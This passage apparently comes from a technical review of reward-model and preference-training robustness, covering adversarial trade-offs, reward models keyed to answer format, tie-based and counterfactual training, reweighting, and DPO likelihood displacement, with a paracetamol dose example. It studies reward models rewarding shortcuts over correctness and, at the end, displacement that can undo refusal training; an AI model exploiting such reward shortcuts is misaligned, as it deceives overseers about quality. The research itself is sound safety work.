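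Researchers tested the argument on handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. One defended model came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's labels matched people's on 63% of 100 images that a program had altered within that limit, and on 12% of 50 images altered by hand. The proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed that changes of that size never turn one digit into another. An undefended network did better on the images where the program's edits had changed the label people gave, matching the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended networks.

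Ordinary tests didn't reveal the problem because the dataset contained almost no such images. A model that ignores all changes smaller than ε can't fit two training examples that differ by less than ε but have different labels. Minimal pairs in the training data would be such examples.

### From pixels to words

The argument applies to any measure of distance, including edit distance and cosine similarity. But it only rules out methods that treat everything within some distance as equivalent. A method that selects harmless edits by their meaning can avoid the trade-off if it selects them correctly.

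Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the trade-off in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One defence, SAFER, randomly replaces words during training with others whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The researchers then searched for synonym swaps that changed a model's verdict and for single antonym swaps that should have changed it but didn't. The table shows how often each search succeeded:

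| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| A2T, another synonym defence | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| Balanced, with both kinds of edit | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made the models much less sensitive to synonyms but more likely to miss a change of meaning. A2T gave less protection against synonyms but had almost no effect on how the models handled antonyms, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The balanced method moves a sentence's vector closer to that of its synonym version and away from that of its antonym version. It reduced both faults with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

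The edits were imperfect. One supposedly harmless edit changed "have continued to operate" to "have incessant to operate", and substituting an antonym doesn't always change the correct verdict. The general pattern still supports the theory, since the method best protected against harmless edits was also the worst at detecting harmful ones.

### How reward models react to wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench that should leave the correct ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing both responses, adding typos or renaming the variables in a program. It tested ten reward models and GPT-4o, and accuracy fell across all types and sizes of model. Of the seven reward models that give numerical scores, the one that scored best on the original benchmark was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 transformations.

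The most revealing transformation swaps the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the correct solution always has its final answer in a box and the wrong one always has it under a heading. The swap could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%. It would not have affected a model that judged only the mathematics, so part of the original accuracy must have come from recognising the box. The single pixel in Jacobsen's digits had the same effect. Oversensitivity to format had concealed how many mathematical errors the model was missing.

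*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looked for smaller effects by measuring a model's confidence, σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), before and after an edit. It tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench's chat pairs with ten kinds of edit. Replacing words in the responses with synonyms significantly lowered confidence in 20 models, and translating the responses did so in 22. One of them was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2025 model that ranks many of RM-Bench's pairs correctly. The edits had much less effect on math and code.

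A drop in confidence doesn't necessarily change the ranking. The synonym result is also hard to interpret, because Zang and colleagues first describe the synonym edits as keeping the meaning, but later as altering the "semantic core" of the response. If a synonym blurred a fact, lower confidence would be appropriate. They also trained policies with ten of the reward models and found a rank correlation of −0.881 between a model's vulnerability and how well its policy coped with similar changes during training. They had chosen the five models for low vulnerability and five for high, which tends to produce a stronger correlation than a random selection would.

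### Equally good answers with different scores

Many questions have several correct answers, and a reward model that ranks them all above the wrong ones may still score some higher than others. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) regard this as a defect. One of their prompts is to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. An older Skywork model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. The gap was large enough to put Farah below Jack Sock, who got −18.8 even though he didn't win anything there that year.

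Training can widen such gaps. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response in a group over the lowest-scoring one. In one group, these were "Color cinematography" (7.719) and "Color motion-picture photography" (7.469), both correct. The model could increase that difference only by learning a preference about wording.

Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two faults separately. If u is the true quality of a response and ε is a gap small enough to count as a tie, then

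discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b))

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b)).

Their remedy replaces the rewards with a few whole-number levels. It runs the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of its internal units each time, and uses the variation to estimate the uncertainty σ of each reward. For two responses whose rewards differ by m, the probability that the true gap is smaller than Δ is

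Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Responses join the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. Each group then gets a whole number according to its rank.

They tested this on the part of *RewardBench 2* where several answers are correct:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Prompts with every correct answer above every wrong one |
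|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Viswanathan and colleagues call the loss of discriminative ability modest. The results look worse in the last column, which is one of the benchmark's standard measures, because a single tie between a correct answer and a wrong one is enough to fail a prompt, and grouping creates many such ties.

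Grouped rewards worked better than raw rewards in training. In one experiment, 20% of a reward model's training pairs favoured hedged language over confident language. A policy trained on the raw rewards answered a riddle with "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar", while one trained on grouped rewards answered "I am a Casino." With the four public reward models, grouping raised scores on mathematics and instruction-following tests by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. It was never significantly worse, although one badly failed run with Skywork V2 lowered the average on a mathematics test from 51.6 to 33.4.

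### Could the remedies hide a wrong dose?

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Viswanathan and colleagues tested their remedy on minimal pairs, so we have to infer the risk from how each method works.

Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each response y as ỹ, then trained a reward model to match the human rating s while giving both versions similar scores:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², with α = 10.

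The second term compares a response only with its own paraphrase. It can encourage equal scores for "4,000 mg" and "4 g" without requiring the same score for "8,000 mg". But a bad paraphrase that dropped the four-hour gap would teach the model that the omission doesn't matter. The researchers checked a small number of paraphrases by hand but had no strict guarantee that the meaning stayed the same. A model could also reduce the penalty by becoming less responsive to changes in general.

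Their results are compatible with some loss of this kind. Accuracy on the transformed pairs rose for chat and reasoning but fell for safety, from 75.3% to 73.1%. On the original benchmark, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4% for Chat Hard, which tests subtle differences, and from 84.6% to 78.9% for safety. These drops could come from missing real details or from losing a shortcut such as the box, and only a test with harmful edits could show which.

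Grouping the rewards is a more direct threat. Suppose the 4,000 mg and 8,000 mg answers score 2.00 and 1.99, each with an uncertainty of 0.05. With Δ at 0.1, the formula gives a probability of 0.84 that the difference is negligible. This exceeds the 0.8 that Viswanathan and colleagues require for three of their models, so the two answers would get the same reward. Best-of-n selection would have picked the correct answer from the raw scores, but after grouping it would have to choose between the two at random.

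The thresholds they used are far larger than 0.1 for some models, including both Skywork models, where Δ was 10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 10 corresponds to a 99.995% probability that the first answer is better, so an answer with the wrong dose could receive a considerably lower reward than the correct one and still end up in the same group.

They prove that suitable levels can remove oversensitivity without losing discriminative ability. But the proof assumes that equally good answers always differ less in reward than answers one step apart in true quality. The Schrödinger's cat answers violate that assumption, since a few extra words changed the reward much more than the error did. When a detail affects the reward so little, grouping can't separate it from differences in style.

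### Harmful and harmless edits of the same size

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both faults in seven judges, which assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set the cut-offs so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of harmful ones. A test of consistency alone would have missed the judges' failure to respond to most harmful edits.

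The two kinds of edit should also be similar in size. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), for example, combines paraphrases and added blank lines with rewrites that clearly violate the grading criteria. A judge that detects only large changes in content could pass all of those tests and still miss a change to a single digit. Many of the embedding tests had the opposite mismatch, comparing a full paraphrase with a one-word error.

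For the paracetamol answer, a well-matched control for "8,000 mg" is "4000 mg" without the comma. Both edits change one character in the same number, but only the first changes the dose. For a missing warning, the control would be deleting a sentence of similar length that has no bearing on safety.

Some of the harmless edits in Ghafouri's study of clinical agents came close to this standard because they only added a trailing zero to a reported number. A potassium level of 3.1 might become 3.10, which closely matches the harmful change from 3.1 to 4.1.

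The harmless edits had little effect on discrimination, but Ghafouri gives no separate figure for them, so a small increase in false alarms could be hidden. Gemma 3 27B flagged so few of the unedited correct runs that two extra flags among the 60 controls would roughly double its false-alarm rate. None of the controls deleted a harmless step, so they don't show whether the judges that caught most of the skipped laboratory checks would also have flagged a run for leaving out an unnecessary lookup.

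## Does training reward models on edited pairs help?

A reward model that misses a wrong dose may have trained on too few pairs in which the dose decided the label. One possible remedy is to write such pairs and add them to the training data, a method called counterfactual augmentation. Researchers first tried it on programs that classify film reviews.

### Flipping a label with a small edit

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers 65 cents per review to turn positive IMDb reviews into negative ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary edits. One worker made a review positive by replacing "worst" with "wildest" and raising its rating from 3 stars to 8.

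The researchers then trained classifiers on original reviews, edited reviews or both. The table shows percentage accuracy for a simple linear classifier that counts words and for the language model BERT:

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
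| Both, 3,400 in all | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than chance on edited ones. Doubling the number of original reviews barely helped, so the gain from combining original and edited reviews didn't come from having more data. Training on the combined set lowered the score on original reviews by less than two points.

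The edits break the correlation between the verdict and words that don't cause it. In the original reviews, "horror" appeared more often with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. Suppose 100 reviews contain "horror", 70 negative and 30 positive. The workers reverse each verdict but leave the genre alone, so their edits add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews. The combined set has 100 of each, and "horror" no longer predicts the verdict. Only the words the workers changed still do.

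The benefit carried over to other kinds of text. BERT trained on the combined set was more accurate than BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews, by 5.1 points on Amazon product reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews.

### What the editors leave alone

The same arithmetic can remove a useful feature. If every edit to a set of medical answers changes a dose, the sentence about the four-hour gap appears as often in the rejected answers as in the preferred ones, so training on those pairs doesn't teach the model whether to reward that sentence.

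In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) prove that, for a linear model, useful features that the edits never change become indistinguishable from accidental ones. In their setting, where the accidental features are as strong as the useful ones, augmentation makes the model worse if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

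They also sorted real edits by kind and trained the language model RoBERTa on one kind at a time. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the columns show accuracy on different kinds of edit:

| Training data | Swapped words | Inserted words | Number words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
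| Swapped words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on swapped or inserted words helped with edits of the same kind. But the model trained without any edits did best on number words and negation, which are the differences in several of the paracetamol pairs.

This neglect doesn't always happen. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, training on swapped words raised accuracy on number words from 61.0% to 70.8%. Edits made up only about 7% of the training data, so the model could still learn other features from thousands of ordinary examples.

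Training on edits can also teach a model a new shortcut. People often reverse a sentence's meaning by inserting "not", so a model learns to treat the word as a sign of contradiction. When Joshi and He tested sentences that contained a negation but didn't contradict anything, accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training on edits. A reward model could similarly learn to favor answers that contain "do not".

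When Joshi and He included more kinds of edit without changing the number of examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose. Still, training on ordinary examples worked as well as training on edited ones at around 2,000 examples, and better beyond that. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding edited examples did not improve generalization and sometimes made a model less robust.

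One response is to loosen the edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, more natural changes, which in some settings worked better for sentiment than edits made by hand. Looser edits add variety but no longer isolate the one detail that matters.

### Crome: edits plus ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adapted the idea to reward models. Their method, Crome, starts from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and adds new pairs in four steps:

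1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, lists five attributes that ought to determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance.
2. Gemini rewrites a rejected answer to improve one attribute, or a preferred answer to damage one, and tries to leave everything else alone. The better version becomes the preferred response in a new pair.
3. The researchers take two answers to one question, attach both to an unrelated question, and label the pair a tie.
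4. A reward model trained only on the original pairs scores the new ones, and the researchers discard those it already handles well. An edited pair stays if the model gives the better answer less than an 80% chance of winning. A tie stays if the model gives either answer more than a 70% chance.

The final training set is about three and a half times the size of the original. Edited pairs use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie with a reward gap of Δ, the loss is

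−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal. A gap of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.13.

The tied pairs are included because no edit changes only what it is meant to change. If Gemini makes an explanation of paracetamol clearer, it will often make the explanation longer too, and the reward model could learn to reward the length. Both versions are equally useless as answers to a question about growing tomatoes, however clear they are. Labelling them a tie for that question teaches the model not to reward extra length by itself.

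Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties that paired an answer with its paraphrase, and ties that paired a preferred answer with a rejected one that Gemini had rewritten to match the preferred answer's content but not its style. Adding any of the three kinds of tie gave better results than training on edits alone, both on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which applies harmless transformations to RewardBench's pairs. Ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and the matched-content ties did best on reWordBench.

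The researchers compared Crome with two baselines. One was ordinary training on the original pairs. The other was RRM, an earlier method that adds answers borrowed from other questions. These are the percentage accuracies with Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base model:

| Model and training | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each answer, ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 |
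| Scores each answer, RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 65.7 |
| Scores each answer, Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 69.8 |
| Compares two answers, ordinary | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| Compares two answers, RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Compares two answers, Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |

Crome also averaged 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM with two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B. In best-of-n selection from 32 answers, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 42.1% with the ordinary model to 39.4% with Crome.

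The large gain in the Safety column mostly concerns refusals, so Chat Hard better indicates how a model would treat a wrong dose. Crome beat ordinary training on Chat Hard by 7 to 17 points with every base model and format, which is good evidence that edited pairs help. But it scored below RRM, which makes no targeted edits, in three of six comparisons.

The benefit also depends partly on which model writes the edits. When the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

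### When a tie isn't a tie

When two answers are paired with an unrelated question, labeling them a tie is reasonable if they differ in length or tone, but a false dose is dangerous wherever it appears. Suppose the 4,000 mg and 8,000 mg answers are paired with the tomato question. Neither helps the gardener, but one could still hurt somebody, and the tie label trains the reward model to score them equally. A capable model might learn that the dose matters only when the question is about medicine, while a weaker one could learn to give doses less weight in general. Srivastava and colleagues did not test for this.

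Ties do have a theoretical advantage over ordinary data. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a policy trained with DPO comes to rely on an irrelevant feature such as length. The feature may predict the winner directly, or it may accompany features that do. Both patterns come from the source of the data, so collecting more pairs from that source doesn't remove them. In a tie, the two responses have the same content and are equally likely to be labeled "preferred", so training can only push the model to ignore the difference between them.

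In Moya and colleagues' analysis, a tie's effect on the model during training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the reward gap the model currently assigns to the tied responses. This factor is 0.76 for a gap of 2, 0.05 for a gap of 0.1, and zero when the model is already indifferent. They therefore selected the ties with the largest gaps, which reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

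That rule could backfire for safety-critical details. Suppose a language model accidentally changes 4,000 mg to 8,000 mg while restyling the paracetamol answer. A reward model that detects the error will assign a large gap to this supposed tie. Selection by gap would choose the pair early and train the reward model to ignore the error. Crome's filter has the same weakness, since it keeps the ties on which the model has a strong preference. Comparing the numbers, units and negations on the two sides of a tie would be an easy precaution.

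### Reweighting instead of editing

*Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, leaves the text of the training data alone and changes how much each pair counts. The first step is to train a reward model normally, here on 74,508 pairs. The researchers then sample many slightly different versions of its parameters. If the versions that do better on a certain training pair also tend to do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. In symbols, the effect of extra weight on pair z is proportional to

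−Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L),

where φ is the loss on the hard comparisons, ℓ_z is the loss on the pair and L is the average training loss.

The researchers use these numbers, one for each pair at each level of difficulty, to solve for weights that should lower the loss on hard comparisons and raise it on easy ones, then retrain from scratch. About 5% of the pairs get negative weights, and for those they swap the preferred and rejected responses.

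The 14-point gain on hard comparisons varied by domain. Accuracy on these comparisons more than doubled in chat, from 29.9% to 65.9%, but stayed at 29% in code. On prompts that only sound alarming, accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues traced most of that collapse to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer helpful answer is preferred to a short refusal. The new weights were meant to correct style bias, but because they discouraged length, they nearly removed these pairs from training and reversed the labels of 27% of them. This taught the model something false about refusals, which did not show in the overall average. Restoring the pairs' normal weight cut the loss from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain on hard comparisons.

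A second set of weights, with a separate target for each domain, avoided the collapse. It also raised normal accuracy in chat from 73.2% to 77.7%, and this measure is the closest RM-Bench comes to a test on minimal pairs. Normal accuracy in math and code did not improve. The chat gain is less convincing because the targets also came from RM-Bench. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 77.4% to 73.1%.

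The method also takes a lot of computing time, about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, although the first set of weights worked nearly as well or better on two other sizes of Gemma 2. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gain on hard comparisons was only 2.8 points.

Reweighting can't add a comparison that the data lacks. If no pair in the training set is decided by a difference in dose, someone has to write one. Even then, the reward model may learn little from it, because near-identical pairs produce weak updates, as Xie and colleagues showed.

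### From planted errors to natural ones

The mistake in an edited pair is deliberate. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with natural errors than with deliberate ones, so a model trained on edited pairs might learn to recognise signs of editing rather than the errors themselves.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small language models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 sudokus step by step. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted wrong steps, each followed by a note that the step was wrong and then the correct step. Then they gave the models solutions that stopped just after an error and checked whether the models flagged the error in their next step. They inserted some of these errors themselves and took others from a version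 of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Unrealistic errors don't explain the drop. For multiplication, the researchers sampled 10,000 planted errors at each point where a model had gone wrong, and in at least 95% of cases one of them matched the natural error exactly. The planted errors differed in context because the injector placed them at random, while a model goes wrong where it mistakes a particular wrong step for a correct one. That probably makes its own errors unusually hard for it to detect. The problem may be smaller for reward models, which usually judge another model's text, though many share a base model with the policy.

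Evidence from detectors that judge other people's text is more encouraging. *HalluPeer (2026)* trained detectors on false statements inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers. On 1,161 real reviews from another conference, a detector based on Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors that human annotators had identified, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Training on inserted errors therefore transferred to real ones, with a discrimination (recall minus false-alarm rate) of about 0.78. But if each error was in a different review, the detector also flagged about 250 sound reviews, so only 7% of its warnings were right. With only 20 errors to find, its true recall could be as low as 83%.

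Developers have several ways to narrow the gap between artificial and natural errors. *StructReward* (2026) takes correct solutions written by the model being trained and has a stronger model rewrite exactly one step, so the text around the artificial error is natural. The model being trained then learns to locate the changed step and pick the correct version. *CECOR* (2026), which corrects false claims, trains first on artificial errors and then on false claims from fact-checking datasets. *HAD* (2025) trained its detectors mostly on inserted errors. It acknowledges that these don't capture the variety of natural errors, but notes that natural errors are costly to label.

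A compromise is to make a model err without telling it how. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of tests for false statements, calls such errors semi-natural and cites a dataset that withholds the information needed to answer a question. To produce minimal pairs this way, a developer could ask a model for drug doses without a reference, keep the wrong answers, and have a pharmacist correct only the wrong detail. The error would be the model's own and the preferred response would be the edited one, as when a security repair pairs real flawed code with its correction.

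### Details that nobody has trained on

None of these studies trained a reward model on wrong doses or missing warnings and then measured whether it could detect new ones. Crome's edits target broad attributes such as factuality, and a rewrite that damages factuality may change several statements. The weights in *Patterning in Practice* come from style.

A closer test could build its training pairs with instructions that Farrow and colleagues published for having a language model insert a single dangerous error into a health answer. The model may change one dose or one timing, whichever carries more risk, and must update every mention so that the answer doesn't contradict itself. Researchers could train a reward model on pairs with wrong doses, then test it on wrong timings, reversed warnings and omissions, all absent from its training. Testing it on harmless edits of the same size would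 show whether it had merely learned to penalize numbers.

The closest existing result comes from Zheng and colleagues' medical step-checker, which caught far more missing safety checks when its training included examples of them. Training on other errors was evidently a poor substitute, as Joshi and He's results would predict. A developer who wants a reward model to notice when the four-hour gap is missing should probably delete some warnings from the training answers as well as changing the doses.

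## What happens when a model is trained directly on near-identical pairs?

Training a policy with DPO on the paracetamol pair can make the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong one, yet less likely than it was before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (February 2026) cites eleven works on DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both answers.

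### A loss that only counts the gap

DPO puts its implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, this gives

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]),

where the reference model π_ref is usually a copy of the policy from before training and β is often 0.1. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.20 for the 4,000 mg answer and 0.10 for the 8,000 mg answer. (Real probabilities of whole answers are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.) Here are two ways training could go:

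| | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 mg answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 8,000 mg answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All other answers | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In both outcomes, the correct answer goes from twice as probable as the wrong one to ten times as probable, so the loss is identical. But in Outcome B the policy gives the correct answer half as often as before. The displaced probability goes to other answers, and the loss does not control which ones. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one, as "4 g" would be, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

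A reward model trained on the same pair doesn't have this problem. If training lowers both of its scores by 1, the ranking stays the same and no other answer's score rises. By contrast, lowering both answers' log-probabilities by 1 cuts each answer's probability by 63% and shifts that probability to other answers. A reward model's main difficulty is that close pairs give it a weak training signal.

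### How shared words pull the correct answer down

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) work out what one small training step does. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each answer more likely. Then

change in log π(y⁺) ≈ C (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

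change in log π(y⁻) ≈ C (g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²),

where C is positive. If g⁺ is (2, 0), g⁻ is (3, 1) and C is 0.1, the dot product is 6 and the squared lengths are 4 and 10. The preferred log-probability falls by 0.2 and the rejected one by 0.4. The gap has grown, as the loss demands, but both answers have become less likely.

The preferred answer loses probability whenever g⁺ · g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². This can happen only if g⁻ is longer than g⁺, which Yuan and colleagues often observed.

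They also analyse pairs that differ in a single token, using a simplified model. Before the difference, the words and their context are identical, so training raises and lowers the same probabilities and the effects cancel. At the difference, the correct token becomes more probable. After it, the two answers contain the same words in slightly different contexts, and lowering the probability of those words in the rejected answer also lowers it in the preferred one. The proof assumes that these later words are at least as probable after the correct token as after the wrong one. The total drop grows with the amount of shared text after the difference. In the paracetamol answers, the dose is the eighth word of 40, so 32 shared words follow it.

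A small experiment with GPT-2 supports this. The model was trained to prefer the correct label for a message's sentiment. Training made the correct answer more likely when the two answers were just "Positive." and "Negative." When both continued with "sentiment", the correct answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

Pal and colleagues had already seen the preferred answer lose probability on pairs with a small edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into the other). Their remedy in *Smaug* (2024), called DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty inside the square brackets of the DPO loss:

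λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y⁺|x) / π(y⁺|x))).

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred answer is at least as probable as it is under the reference model. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that the penalty's weight, λ, was set between 5 and 500. With λ at 5, the loss for Outcome B rises from 0.62 to 0.79, which is higher than before training, and the loss for Outcome A doesn't change.

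In Yuan and colleagues' tests on summaries of Reddit posts, plain DPO tended to lower the probability of both responses, while DPO-Positive consistently raised the probability of the preferred one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that DPO-Positive's penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability is close to zero. It also objects that rejected responses still dominate training, which can make unrelated text more likely. The first objection depends on the penalty's weight, λ, since a λ of 5 is enough to rule out Outcome B.

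### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

Shared text can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found displacement with answers that consist of one token. They gave three language models a statement and had them reply whether they agreed. Each model first learned to give the preferred reply through ordinary supervised training, then trained with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

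| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred reply | Some replies that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

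When the two replies had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to replies that meant the opposite of the preferred one.

This happens because of how the model uses vectors to choose a token. At each position, the network computes a hidden vector h, and every token z in the vocabulary has a vector W_z. The dot product h · W_z is the token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, so the remaining direction may have little to do with "No".

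Suppose the first number in each vector stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (3, 0), "Never" at (4, 3) and "Yes" at (−3, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −3). Adding a tenth of that to h lowers the score of "No" by 0.3 and "Never" by 1.3, but raises "Yes" by 0.3. If these were the only three tokens and their probabilities started at 85%, 5% and 10%, "No" would fall to 81% and "Never" to 2%, while "Yes" would rise to 17%. "Never" expresses disagreement more strongly than "No", so moving h away from "Never" also moves it toward agreement.

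Yuan and colleagues' theory predicts that a preferred answer of one token should gain probability. But the theory assumes that only the last layer is trained and that its input, h, stays fixed, while Razin and colleagues let h change. The two groups' experiments also used different models and data, so they don't show when a single-token pair is safe.

### A score for finding the harmful pairs

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

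CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

S⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The first term is the dot product of S⁺ and S⁻, which measures how much the two sums overlap and pulls the preferred answer's probability down. The second term is the dot product of S⁺ with itself, which pushes that probability up. A higher CHES therefore predicts a larger fall. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. If S⁺ is (2, 0) and S⁻ is (3, 1), CHES is 6 − 4, or 2.

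The underlying theorem assumes that training can adjust every hidden vector freely. In a real network, the vectors all come from the same parameters, so changing one changes others. The theorem also describes only the immediate effect of training, in the limit of very small steps. Each pair of positions in the theorem has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, but CHES sets them all to 1 because the researchers found that most were positive.

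Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by CHES and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Despite the score's simplifications, preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher CHES. Neither edit distance nor the dot product of the two final hidden vectors predicted the loss.

This doesn't refute Pal and colleagues, because UltraFeedback's paired answers usually come from different models and probably include few near-copies. For the two paracetamol answers, S⁺ and S⁻ would be almost equal, so CHES would be close to zero. The pair would probably still rank near the top of an ordinary dataset under a version of CHES that uses averages to remove the effect of length, because most pairs there overlap less and score below zero.

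### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. Otherwise, a small reward model determined the preference. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs.

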